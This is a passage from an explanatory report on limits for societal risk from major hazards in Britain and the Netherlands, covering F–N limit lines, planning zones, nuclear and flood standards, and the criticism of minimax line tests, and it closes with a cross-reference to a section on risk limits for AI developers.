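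Suppose a shut-off valve would remove a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident with 50 deaths. It would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year, worth £16,500. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of ten, the operator would have to install the valve if it cost less than £165,000 a year. Like other cost-benefit calculations, this one gives large accidents no extra weight.

### The limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths

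In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

A site can meet the individual limits and still fail the 2001 criterion. Suppose a chemical works has a gas release once in 1,000 years, and each release kills 50 of the 20,000 people living nearby, with the wind determining which 50. If everyone is equally likely to be among the victims, each resident's risk is 1/1,000 × 50/20,000, or 2.5 in a million a year. That is one-fortieth of the individual limit for the public, but the accident is five times as frequent as the criterion allows.

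The criterion covers only one size of accident. To extend it to others, HSE assumed a slope of 1 in its guidance for inspectors. The limit line is then F = C/N, and the known point gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so

F = 0.01/N

The table compares this line with a steeper line through the same point and with the line that the transport committee based on Canvey.

| Deaths (N) | 2001 criterion, slope 1 | 2001 criterion, slope 2 | Transport committee's line |
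|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 |

With a slope of 2, the limit would be 20 times stricter for accidents with 1,000 deaths, but five times more lenient for accidents with ten. HSE published only one point, which is not enough to determine which slope is right.

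The table also shows that the 2001 criterion is ten times stricter than the transport committee's line. The frequency stayed at 1 in 5,000, but the number of deaths fell from 500 to 50. This is odd, because HSE traced its criterion to Canvey and said that the committee had endorsed the limit. HSE did not explain the change when it set out the criterion. One possible reason is that the committee's limit was for a whole community, which might live near several sites, whereas the 2001 limit is for a single site. The ministers' decision about Canvey cannot by itself justify the stricter figure.

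If a hazard kills either everyone exposed or no one, the individual limit allows a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, however many people are exposed. The line F = 0.01/N allows the same frequency for 100 people and a lower one for any larger group. For 10,000 people, it allows 1 in a million a year, a hundredth of the individual limit.

The guidance for inspectors also included a limit on expected deaths, derived from the line. The limit was 75,000, apparently in millionths of a death per year, which is 0.075 deaths a year. That is the total for a site whose F–N curve follows the line exactly up to accidents with 1,000 deaths. The chemical works with the gas release has 0.05 expected deaths a year, so it would pass this test even though it exceeds the 2001 criterion fivefold.

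HSE described the criterion's numerical limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense. It said that the criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. This restriction is reasonable because the criterion was based on a judgement about a particular kind of industry, with its own benefits and ways of reducing the risk. The criterion was also meant especially for cases with some choice about whether to accept the hazard, such as whether a chemical works should go on operating next to a housing estate.

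Even for industrial sites, "intolerable" was a weaker term for accidents with many deaths than for individual risk. According to the guidance for inspectors, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people might die at once. Operators were supposed to take inexpensive measures voluntarily and make larger improvements when they replaced old plant.

### Nuclear power and the problem of adding up

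The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had used Canvey to judge nuclear power before it published the 2001 criterion. Its 1992 paper on nuclear risk also discussed the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods. The barrier was specified so that the chance of a tide overtopping it would be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that where society has little choice but to accept a major risk, it wants the yearly chance to be below 1 in 1,000 and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000. HSE thought that people might reasonably demand a lower chance for nuclear power, because they had some choice about whether to have it.

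HSE called these comparisons rough, and the one with the barrier is especially weak. The barrier reduces a natural danger, so its specification shows how much protection the government was prepared to build, not how much new danger people would accept from a power station.

To compare reactors with Canvey, HSE chose a nuclear accident of similar gravity, one that would cause between 100 and 1,000 deaths, either immediately or later from cancer. Several differences made the comparison difficult. A nuclear accident could make land and buildings unusable for a long time, and people may fear radiation more than fire or drowning. However, most of the deaths from a nuclear accident would occur years later.

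HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance as Canvey of killing hundreds of people. If Canvey's chance was 1 in 5,000 a year, each reactor's would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year.

The number of reactors matters because an accident could happen at any of them. In 1988 HSE suggested a limit for a whole programme of modern reactors, which together should have no more than one such accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it thought this limit was impractical, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time. HSE therefore preferred to limit the risk from each plant.

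A limit on the risk from each plant does not limit the total risk from all plants. If 35 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance of one at any of them would be about 1 in 2,900 a year, higher than the figure for Canvey. Farmer's line for reactor accidents had a similar gap.

Britain had about 35 power reactors in 1992, and their designers had not used modern methods of estimating risk. An accident at some French reactors could also affect southern Britain. HSE left the French reactors out of its calculations, and said that the risk from them and from existing British reactors "exists and is accepted". This may have been realistic, but it meant that the comparison with Canvey covered a hypothetical set of modern reactors and not the whole nuclear risk that people in Britain faced.

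The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has taken over this work from HSE, also sets its target for each site. Its Safety Assessment Principles (2014) give two frequencies for accidents that cause 100 or more immediate or delayed deaths. New plants should at least meet the basic safety level of 1 in 100,000 a year. The objective is 1 in 10 million a year, below which inspectors need not press for further improvements. HSE's criterion for other industries, F = 0.01/N, would allow 1 in 10,000 a year at 100 deaths, so the basic level is ten times stricter and the objective a thousand times stricter.

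Ten nuclear sites that only just met the basic level would have a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit that HSE had suggested in 1988 for the entire programme. British regulators may change how they treat nuclear risk. According to the law firm TLT's *infrastructure planning blog 42*, the government planned to agree a "Proportionality Action Plan" with regulators and the industry by summer 2026, partly to ensure that they define risk proportionately.

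### The 2007 consultation

Between 2001 and 2004, HSE estimated the societal risk around every site under the COMAH regulations. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 criterion. HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009) said that about 55 sites were likely to need new policies.

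A site can come to exceed the criterion without any change to the plant if the nearby population grows. If that population doubles, the individual risk at each house stays the same, but an accident may kill twice as many people. HSE's planning advice considered the number of people in a proposed development, but not those who already lived in the area. A series of developments could therefore raise the societal risk considerably, even if each one seemed acceptable.

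In April 2007 the government asked for views on taking societal risk into account in safety measures at the sites and in decisions about building around them. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* summarises the 94 responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 97% wanted to use societal risk in controlling major hazard sites, and 96% wanted planning authorities to consider it.

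Respondents agreed less about who should pay. When a new development would raise the risk significantly, 60% of those who answered favoured considering a way to share the cost of extra safety measures. Some companies thought it unfair that they might have to pay because planners had allowed more people to live near their sites. Most respondents wanted whoever increased the risk to pay, which would mean the developer if the cause was new housing.

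Respondents also asked whether the calculations should include a scale aversion factor. O'Donnell describes a literature review that found little evidence that society is averse to accidents because they are large, rather than because people dread them, see them as a warning or blame them on a company or the government. O'Donnell also describes a report by the consultancy ERM, which found some support for considering scale aversion in the overall decision but concluded that most opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk.

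This fits the evidence from the British surveys. There is also a practical objection, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose an index scores each development by the square of the number of people at risk. One development with 500 people scores 250,000, but ten developments of 50 people score only 25,000 in total. A developer could get a much lower score by splitting one application into ten, although the same 500 people would be at risk. With a slope of 1, the total would be the same either way.

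O'Donnell presented sample limit lines with no explicit scale aversion. In its guidance, HSE likewise advised inspectors to base judgements on expected deaths rather than on an older index that gave more weight to large accidents.

After the consultation, ministers agreed to go ahead with work on implementation. HSE began trials with three local planning authorities, covering seven major hazard sites. One idea was a map showing the expected deaths in each hectare, so that planners could see where more housing would add most to the risk. HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010/11, if other government departments agreed.

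The plan does not seem to have produced a new national limit. HSE's current planning method still relies on zones of individual risk and has no F–N limit line. One difficulty was that the government also wanted land for housing and a good environment for industrial investment. The board that investigated the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot disaster recognised this in *Recommendations on land use*, saying that decisions about societal risk "necessarily entail political judgements".

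### Planning advice in 2025 and 2026

HSE now divides the area around a major hazard site into three zones. For most chemical sites, the boundaries lie where a hypothetical resident would have a yearly chance of 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million of receiving a dangerous dose or worse. Such a dose would cause severe distress or injury to most people and could kill those who are especially vulnerable. HSE's advice then depends on the zone and on who would use the new buildings:

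| Type of development | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workplaces | Not against | Not against | Not against |
| Homes and places for the general public | Against | Not against | Not against |
| Places for vulnerable people | Against | Against | Not against |
| Very large places for vulnerable people, or very large outdoor venues | Against | Against | Against |

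The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) moves large developments to a stricter row of its decision table. But its online tool cannot account for earlier gradual building around a site, so planning authorities have to watch for it. They also make the final decision, because HSE only gives advice.

A recent case at Runcorn, in north-west England, shows how much weight societal risk can have. A developer wanted to build up to 545 homes in the inner zone around a large chemicals complex. On 9 March, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2026) refused permission, after a planning inspector held a public inquiry and recommended refusal.

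The inspector found that there was "no nationally set or agreed measurement of risk". Halton Borough Council, the local planning authority, accepted new buildings where the yearly risk of death was below 10 in a million, and the proposed homes met that test. HSE's boundary for the inner zone was also 10 in a million, but for the risk of receiving a dangerous dose. HSE's threshold was stricter than the council's because a dangerous dose does not kill everyone who receives it.

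The council had taken its threshold from the one used around airports. The inspector rejected this comparison because air crashes mainly endanger small areas at the ends of runways, whereas toxic gas could spread widely. People near a chemical plant might also fear a larger disaster. The inspector therefore considered the possible scale of an accident even when judging a limit on individual risk.

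None of the estimates was reliable enough to settle the matter. The inspector considered the old computer models behind HSE's zones unfit for purpose, but the developer had not fully validated its own model or produced a full risk assessment. The minister refused permission mainly because nobody had satisfactorily shown that future residents would be safe. This outweighed the substantial benefits of new homes and jobs.

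The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government called the "very high societal risk" an important consideration, but agreed with the inspector that it was not enough on its own to prevent development. A plan to extend the Oval cricket ground in London had set a precedent by receiving permission despite a high score on an index of societal risk.

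## Dutch limits for accidents with many deaths

Until the end of 2023, the Netherlands judged chemical sites against a national limit line for accidents with many deaths. This line was much stricter than the British criterion, but it was only a guide value, so local authorities could let a site exceed it if they gave reasons.

### The two tests

The first Dutch test limits location-based risk, which is the risk to an unprotected person who is always present, to 1 in a million a year. The limit has had legal force since 2004. Local authorities must refuse a permit for a plant or building project that would leave homes or other "vulnerable" buildings exposed to a higher risk. They have some freedom to depart from the limit for less vulnerable places, such as sports halls.

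The guide value was the second test. For accidents with ten or more deaths, it set the yearly frequency for each site at

F = 0.001/N²

The Dutch limits are 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. The government gazette, Staatscourant (2002), used the same three death tolls when it defined group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk.

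If a hazard kills either everyone exposed or no one, the individual limit and the guide value allow the same frequency for a group of about 32 people. For larger groups, the guide value is stricter. With 1,000 people exposed, it allows one-thousandth of the frequency allowed by the individual limit.

### From filling stations to chemical plants

In *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*, Ale (2023), a Dutch risk expert who worked on the policy from its early stages, describes how the limits came about. The guide value began with filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) for cars. Low taxes made LPG popular in the 1970s, and applications for new stations rose sharply. In 1978 a road tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people. That December, a fire under a tanker led to an explosion that wrecked an LPG station in the Dutch town of Wijchen,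 but nobody was hurt.

The chief environmental inspector issued a first rule in 1978. It allowed no homes within 25 metres of a station's storage tank, at most two between 25 and 50 metres, eight between 50 and 100 metres, and 15 between 100 and 150 metres. The rule already roughly limited how many people one explosion could kill.

A government committee then considered the whole LPG trade, from import terminals to filling stations. If safety were the only criterion, doing without LPG would always be the best option, so to permit any of the trade the committee had to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable. It could express this in numbers because a study of six installations near Rotterdam, inspired by the one at Canvey Island, had shown that engineers could calculate such risks. In February 1984 ministers sent parliament the first Dutch limits for individual and societal risk.

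About 800 filling stations exceeded the new limits, but the government had enough money to deal with only 204. It put off the rest, and drew up a list of the outstanding problems only after a fireworks depot in Enschede exploded in 2000, killing 23 people.

The policy paper "Premises for Risk Management" extended this approach to other hazards. The government sent it to parliament in 1989 with the national environment plan, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Not all risk are equal* (1995). Ale gives the date as 1986 in one place, perhaps because a preliminary version came out with the environmental programme for 1986–1990. Jonkman and colleagues give 1999 in the text of *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, but this must be a misprint, since their reference list has 1989.

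The limit line drawn for filling stations later applied to every site under the European Union's Seveso directive on major accidents. Jonkman and colleagues note that a small site and a very large one therefore had similar limits, although the cost of reducing the risk could differ greatly.

### Why the slope is 2

The official reason for the slope was social disruption. The environment ministry's letter to parliament, *Vierde Nationaal Milieubeleidsplan* (Ministerie van VROM, 2006), explained that accidents with more than ten deaths cause disproportionately great disruption, so an accident n times as large should be n² times rarer. Ale adds that the public seemed to care much more about the size of a major accident than about its probability, and that the rule in "Premises" was meant to reflect this.

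Both are reasons for a slope above 1, but they would support a slope of 1.2 or 3 as well as they support 2. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compares the rules of several countries and finds no specific argument for a slope of 2. The agency accepts that a large accident can overwhelm the emergency services and the community it strikes, but says that nobody can quantify these effects. It suggests that the slope could be 1 up to about three to five deaths, which ordinary emergency services can handle, and steeper than usual above 500 to 1,000 deaths.

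The height of the line was also a choice. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, used the same slope but allowed accidents of every size to be ten times as frequent.

### Giving reasons

The Dutch government considered making the guide value a legal limit but decided against it. It wanted local politicians to weigh the chance of a disaster against housing, jobs and other interests, and to defend the result in public. A municipality or province had to account to its elected council for any decision that raised the group risk, even if the risk remained below the guide value.

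A decree of 2004 listed what the explanation had to cover. The authority had to state the group risk, how it had weighed that risk and how it planned to reduce it. It also had to consider whether people nearby could get themselves to safety and whether the emergency services could cope. The regional fire service had a right to advise. According to the Ministerie van VROM, a 2005 ruling by a Maastricht court showed that an authority had to state exactly how it would carry out its safety measures and how they would affect the group risk.

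Two towns could reach opposite decisions about the same group risk, for example because one had less land to build on. The ministry accepted this and promised that the national government would not intervene. Many local politicians still treated the guide value as an absolute limit. The ministry objected that they were supposed to consider many other factors, including injuries, property damage and passers-by.

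A later study, Ministerie van VROM's *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, reported a sharp fall in the group risk of major chemical sites. Both the duty to give reasons and changes at the plants that would have happened anyway may have contributed.

### Attention areas instead of a curve

The new Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, kept the limit of 1 in a million for location-based risk but no longer requires authorities to calculate an F–N curve. The Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide by a network of safety specialists, attributes the change to an evaluation which found that officials and citizens could not relate to the curve or the concepts behind it. Planners also tended to use group risk as a check on a finished plan, when it was too late to move a building or change its design.

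"Attention areas" replaced the curve. An attention area is the land around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people indoors. In a fire attention area, the heat from burning fuel could exceed 10 kilowatts per square metre. In an explosion attention area, the blast could exceed 10 kilopascals, or the heat from a bursting tank of liquefied gas could exceed 35 kilowatts per square metre. In a toxic-cloud attention area, poisonous gas could kill people inside a building. For planning, this area ends 1.5 kilometres from the source, even if the gas could travel further. People outdoors may be in danger beyond these boundaries.

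A municipality that wants to allow new buildings in an attention area must consider how to protect the people in them. It can require fire-resistant or blast-resistant construction. Such requirements are compulsory for new hospitals, primary schools and care homes in fire and explosion areas.

Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the fire service's centre for major hazards, explains that authorities licensing a hazardous activity must still take account of group risk, the yearly chance that ten or more people die. They can use the attention areas to do this or ask the company for the old calculation.

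The new maps are much easier to read than an F–N curve, but they leave out most of what the curve showed. An attention area shows how far an accident could reach, but not how many people would die or how likely the accident is, except that planners ignore the rarest ones. Two plants can have identical areas even if one is a thousand times more likely to explode, or if one stands next to a housing estate and the other among fields.

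Companies and local authorities objected to this before the law took effect. They wanted the areas to stop where location-based risk fell to 1 in 100 million a year, a level they regarded as negligible. The infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van IenW), which had taken over the policy, refused in *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023). At about one in three companies, risk falls to that level inside the site or just beyond its boundary. Municipalities there would have had nothing to consider, although an accident could reach much further. The ministry did agree to change the calculation for toxic clouds so that it reflects how long people breathe the gas as well as its concentration.

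### Criticism and amendments in 2025 and 2026

Many municipalities still use group risk to decide when to require stronger buildings. Den Breejen (2025), in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, criticises how they do it. Before 2024 they looked mainly at how much a plan would change the group risk, but now they tend to look at the total group risk. For a railway or pipeline, the calculation covers a kilometre on either side of the plan. Along a transport route, this zone is about 52 hectares, while a small housing plan covers one or two. An existing building 500 metres along the track can therefore determine whether a new one needs expensive protection. Den Breejen, who works for an engineering consultancy, has seen a municipality require protection for a building that an older, unprotected building would shield from the hazard.

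This is a good objection to using group risk to decide on the walls of one small building. Group risk describes the whole population around a hazard, so it is better suited to decisions about the hazard itself or about a large development, which Den Breejen also considers it useful for.

Since 1 July 2025, analysts have had to calculate the risks of transport routes with Safeti-NL, the program they already used for chemical sites. Ministerie van IenW's 2026 draft *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* would add toxic-cloud attention areas of 300 metres along the main roads, railways and waterways for dangerous goods, which already have areas for fire and explosion. It would also end automatic fire-safety requirements for new buildings along 271 stretches of road and 51 of railway, and let municipalities decide there instead, except for buildings such as hospitals. The draft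 sets no date for these changes to take effect.

In its explanation of the draft, the ministry describes the old method as an "abstract curve" from a complex calculation. It argues that attention areas encourage useful measures that would not have changed the curve, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard. The prescribed model did overlook some safety measures. The Danish agency noted that it relied on standard failure rates, so a company that installed extra safety equipment could get the same result as one that did not. But a better model could have corrected that while still calculating how many people might die.

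### Floods

Floods threaten far more people at once than any chemical plant does. Dutch law used to specify the water conditions that each flood defence had to withstand. Since 2017 it has instead set the highest tolerable probability that the defence fails.

The individual limit behind these standards is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times more lenient than the limit for industry. A government committee had proposed 1 in a million in 2008, but Jonkman and colleagues doubted this was feasible. The standard for the dikes follows directly from the 1 in 100,000 limit. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in a polder, the limit allows one flood in 1,000 years, or one in 10,000 years if it would kill 10%.

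TU Delft describes an approach with three tests, for individual risk, societal risk and economic cost, of which the strictest applies. The government applied the principles of this approach when it developed the new standards. Societal risk affects these standards only through the choice of failure probabilities, and they contain no F–N line.

Jonkman and colleagues had earlier estimated the societal risk for each dike ring. They found the line with a slope of 2 that just touched the ring's F–N curve and used the line's constant, C, as a score. IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, scored 150 and the dike ring of South Holland scored 103. The guide value for an industrial site corresponds to a C of 0.001.

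IJsselmonde's score is 150,000 times the guide value, but this ratio does not show how far the area exceeded an acceptable risk, because the score covers a natural hazard to a whole region and the guide value covers the risk that one company imposes on its neighbours. The slope of the Dutch limit also inflates the difference. The Hoeksche Waard scored 28, or 28,000 times the guide value, yet the exponential curve that the researchers assumed for it is at most about six times as high as the British line, F = 0.01/N.

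Individual and societal risk can differ widely, as they do in South Holland. Location-based risk there exceeded 1 in a million a year in only 1.9% of the area that could flood, even without allowing for evacuation. Yet the region had the second-highest societal risk score in the country, because a flood there would kill about 1,600 people on average.

The slope also affects which safety measures look best. Making a flood half as likely halves both the expected deaths and C. Splitting a polder with inner dikes, so that a flood kills half as many people, also halves the expected deaths but divides C by four.

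### A limit for the whole country

A limit for each site does not limit the total risk from all sites, as British regulators found with nuclear reactors. The Delft engineer J. K. Vrijling and colleagues proposed starting with the whole country instead. In the version that TU Delft gives, an activity is acceptable if

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year in the country, and σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly toll. β is the same policy factor as in the Dutch formula for individual risk. The constant k sets how much weight the formula gives to large accidents, and its proposed value is 3. The left-hand side is the "total risk".

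The two installations from the first section each have 0.01 expected deaths a year. The one that kills one person every 100 years has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the one that kills 100 people every 10,000 years has a standard deviation of about 1. Their total risks are 0.31 and 3.01, so by the formula the second is about ten times as bad.

The national limit also leads to a limit for each site. Suppose that a country has M independent sites, each with a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The variances of independent sites add up, so the standard deviation for the country is about N√(Mp). For rare disasters, the expected deaths are small in comparison and we can leave them out. The condition then becomes

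p ≤ C/N², where C = (100β/(k√M))²

This is a limit line with a slope of 2. With k = 3, β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the guide value.

The derivation justifies the slope better than a general appeal to public aversion does, because a slope of 2 follows from the decision to limit the standard deviation. However, it does not show that we should limit the standard deviation rather than expected deaths. The exact match with the guide value also depends partly on the choice of β. With the β of 0.01 used in the individual limit for living near a factory, C would be one-ninth as large.

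The formula's main advantage is that it accounts for the number of sites. If the number doubles, each site's C halves, so the national risk stays within the same limit. This works only if the sites are independent. TU Delft applies the formula to about 100 dike rings with a β of 0.1 and gets a C of 0.11 for each. If all the rings always flooded together, the standard deviation would be ten times higher, and each ring's C would have to be 100 times lower.

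Even without that correction, the limit is very strict. For a flood with 332 deaths, the average for the Hoeksche Waard, a C of 0.11 allows a probability of about 1 in a million a year, whereas the estimated probability was 1 in 2,000.

The formula also fits poorly with the risks people already accept. For driving a car, β is 1, so the limit is 100 deaths a year, but about 650 people die on Dutch roads each year. The formula can also give absurd results when an accident is nearly certain. With k = 3, a 90% chance of 100 deaths has a total risk of 180, while certain death for the same 100 people has a total risk of only 100. Rare disasters do not have this problem, because making them more likely always raises the total risk.

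### The same site in both countries

The invented chemical site with three possible accidents, whose F–N curve appeared earlier, shows how different the two countries' lines are:

| N | The site's F | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch guide value, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000101 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 30 | 0.000101 | 0.00033 | 0.0000011 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 |

The site passes the British test at every size. It exceeds the Dutch guide value by a factor of 10 at ten deaths, about 90 at 30 deaths and 1,000 at 1,000 deaths. To comply, the company would have to reduce the frequency of its worst accident, the gas release, from 1 in a million a year to 1 in a billion. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Dutch guidelines let analysts leave an accident out of the calculation if its frequency is below 1 in 100 million a year, which is ten times higher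 than the frequency the company would have to reach.

Although the Dutch and British lines are far apart, Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that land use around chemical plants and levels of risk were very similar in the two countries. Ale warns that the same number can mean different things in two legal systems. For example, an individual risk of 1 in a million a year is the most that Dutch law allows near homes, while in Britain it is the level below which the regulator usually asks for no further measures.

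Part of the explanation is probably that the Dutch limit, though stricter, was easier to exceed. A Dutch authority could approve a site that exceeded the limit, provided the authority gave good reasons. A British operator who met the British limit still had to keep the remaining risk what HSE calls "as low as reasonably practicable".

The British duty cannot close the whole gap, however. The gas release causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. At the 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, and with costs allowed to reach ten times the benefits, the duty would require the operator to spend no more than £16,500 a year on preventing it. That would rarely pay for a thousandfold reduction in the risk, although established good practice might require more spending.

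Dutch and British rules on where people may live probably mattered more. Both countries used a risk of about 1 in a million a year to keep ordinary homes away from hazardous sites, though the British figure was usually the risk of receiving a dangerous dose rather than of dying. British planning advice was also stricter for large developments, so it limited the number of people at risk without using an F–N curve. Since 2024, Dutch planners have not had to calculate one either.

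## Why limit lines on an F–N diagram can contradict themselves

The British and Dutch limit lines differ in height and slope, but both use the same test, in which a site passes if its F–N curve stays below the line everywhere. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that this test can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Changing the line's height or slope would not solve the problem, which comes from how the test compares a curve with a line.

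### One point decides the result

To compare a site with a limit line, we divide the site's frequency F by the frequency that the line allows at every death toll N. The site passes only if the largest of these ratios, v, is 1 or less. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, call v the "intolerability measure". They describe the test as a minimax rule, because a regulator who used it to choose between systems would pick the one with the smallest maximum ratio.

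The rest of the curve has no effect on v. The invented chemical site from earlier sections could have a fire with 2 deaths, an explosion with 30 or a gas release with 1,000. Against the line 0.01/N, its ratios at those three points are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.10, so v is the largest, 0.30. Preventing every fire would cut expected deaths by a third but leave v unchanged. Making the gas release impossible would lower v by only 1%.

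Two hazards with the same v can also differ greatly in expected deaths. The consultant Niels Peter Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares two that just meet the line 0.01/N. The first has only one possible accident and causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. The second, whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths, causes 0.075. If the first hazard's accident became 10% more frequent, that hazard would fail the test with 0.011 expected deaths a year, even though the second passes with almost seven times as many.

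### Judging two hazards together

The more serious objection is inconsistency. In the counterexample that Evans and Høj give, the line is F = 1/N. One system has an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and another has an accident that kills 100 people, with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Each just meets the line, because 0.1 × 10 and 0.01 × 100 both equal 1. The results change if we treat the two as a single system:

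| N | Combined F | Ratio to the line 1/N | Ratio to the line 2/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

The combined system fails the 1/N limit, but an allowance meant for one system may well be too small for two, so this alone is not much of a contradiction. The fairer comparison is with 2/N, the sum of the two allowances. Two systems that each just meet their own limit should together just meet the combined limit, but v is only 0.55, so every frequency could rise by about 80% before the combined system failed.

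The spare room appears because the two curves touch the line at different death tolls. At N = 10, the system with the smaller accident uses its whole allowance of 0.1 a year, but the other, which has the same allowance, uses only 0.01. Once we combine the systems, the first can use the rest of the second's allowance. If both accidents killed the same number of people, there would be no spare room and v would be exactly 1.

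Two systems that fail separately can therefore pass when combined. If both accidents become 50% more frequent, each system has a v of 1.5 and fails, but together they have a v of 0.825 against 2/N and pass. This breaks Evans and Høj's consistency condition that two systems that are intolerable separately must also be intolerable together. Two systems that pass separately cannot fail together when their limit lines are added, because if each curve stays below its own line, the sum of the curves stays below the sum of the lines.

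The problem arises even when no limit line is doubled. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, reports that Evans and Verlander also considered two airlines and found that moving activities from one to the other could change the verdict.

Suppose one airline flies only small aircraft and has 0.15 crashes a year, each with 10 deaths. A second airline flies only large aircraft and has 0.015 crashes a year, each with 100 deaths. Both exceed the 1/N limit. They then exchange half their fleets, so that each has 0.075 small crashes and 0.0075 large ones a year. Each airline now has a v of 0.825 and passes, although the same aircraft fly the same routes and crash just as often.

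### Adding up the harm

Evans and Verlander proposed minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. A disutility is a number for how bad an outcome is. The regulator gives every accident size a weight w(N), multiplies it by the frequency f(N) of accidents with exactly N deaths, and adds the results:

expected disutility = Σ f(N) × w(N)

If the weight is N, the total is the expected number of deaths. The two systems in the counterexample then score 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1, and together they score 2. With a limit of 1 for each system and 2 for both, they just pass, separately and together. If the accidents become 50% more frequent, the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the systems fail both separately and together. The airlines cannot pass by exchanging aircraft, because their scores always add up to 3 and at least one airline must exceed its limit of 1.

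The scores also add up with any other weight. With a weight of N², the systems score 10 and 100 separately and 110 together. The choice still matters, because the system with the larger accident now counts as ten times worse instead of equally bad.

If the weight matches the line's slope, the two methods agree about a hazard with only one possible accident. They can disagree when a hazard has several, because the weighted total includes all of them and the line test depends on one point. In an example from Jongejan, a plant has two possible accidents, one with 10 deaths at a frequency of 0.01 a year and one with 100 deaths at 0.0001 a year. A regulator finds this just acceptable and draws a limit that exactly fits the plant's curve, which allows accidents with 10 or more deaths a combined frequency of 0.0101 a year.

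The company then makes the larger accident impossible. If the regulator counts every death equally, the smaller accident could now happen 0.011 times a year without raising the total harm. If the regulator instead weights each accident by N², the smaller one could happen 0.02 times a year. The line still allows only 0.0101, which would be right only if an accident with 100 deaths were no worse than one with 10.

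Calculating expected disutility requires regulators to agree on a weight for each accident size, and their disagreement over slopes shows that they haven't. Using a limit line has the same problem, because its slope also implies these weights but makes them harder to see.

The weighted total also has weaknesses. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, shows that the usual weights account for aversion to disasters but not for uncertainty about how often they happen. For example, if experts think an accident's frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year, the total is the same as if they knew it to be about 1 in 2,000. Bedford proposes a formula with two parameters, one for aversion to disasters and one for aversion to risk. Jongejan adds that people may judge an accident with ten deaths differently if many smaller accidents have also happened,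 and a simple sum doesn't reflect this. These are reasons to refine the total, but not to prefer the line, which can't account for either concern.

### Site, company, industry or country

A regulator also has to decide what counts as one hazard. Imagine a country with four dangerous industries, each with 100 identical plants. Every plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people. The British line, 0.01/N, allows such accidents a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. The result depends on the unit to which the regulator applies it:

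| Unit | Frequency per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| A company with five sites | 1 in 4,000 | 2.5 times |
| An industry with 100 sites | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| The whole country | 1 in 50 | 200 times |

A fixed limit on expected deaths would have the same problem, since these also grow with the number of sites.

A limit designed for one kind of unit may make no sense for another. In *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source* (2022), the Flemish officials Schaerlaekens and Derbaix report that the Dutch authorities tried applying their industrial line to Schiphol airport, which greatly exceeded it. Because an airport brings different benefits, they conclude that the line was unsuitable for it, not that the airport was unacceptable. A limit per site also does nothing to prevent growth in the number of sites, but they expect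 this to matter less in practice than population growth around existing ones. That is plausible for chemical plants, but less so for an industry that is growing quickly. "Could a limit on societal risk be written for AI?" discusses this problem for AI developers.

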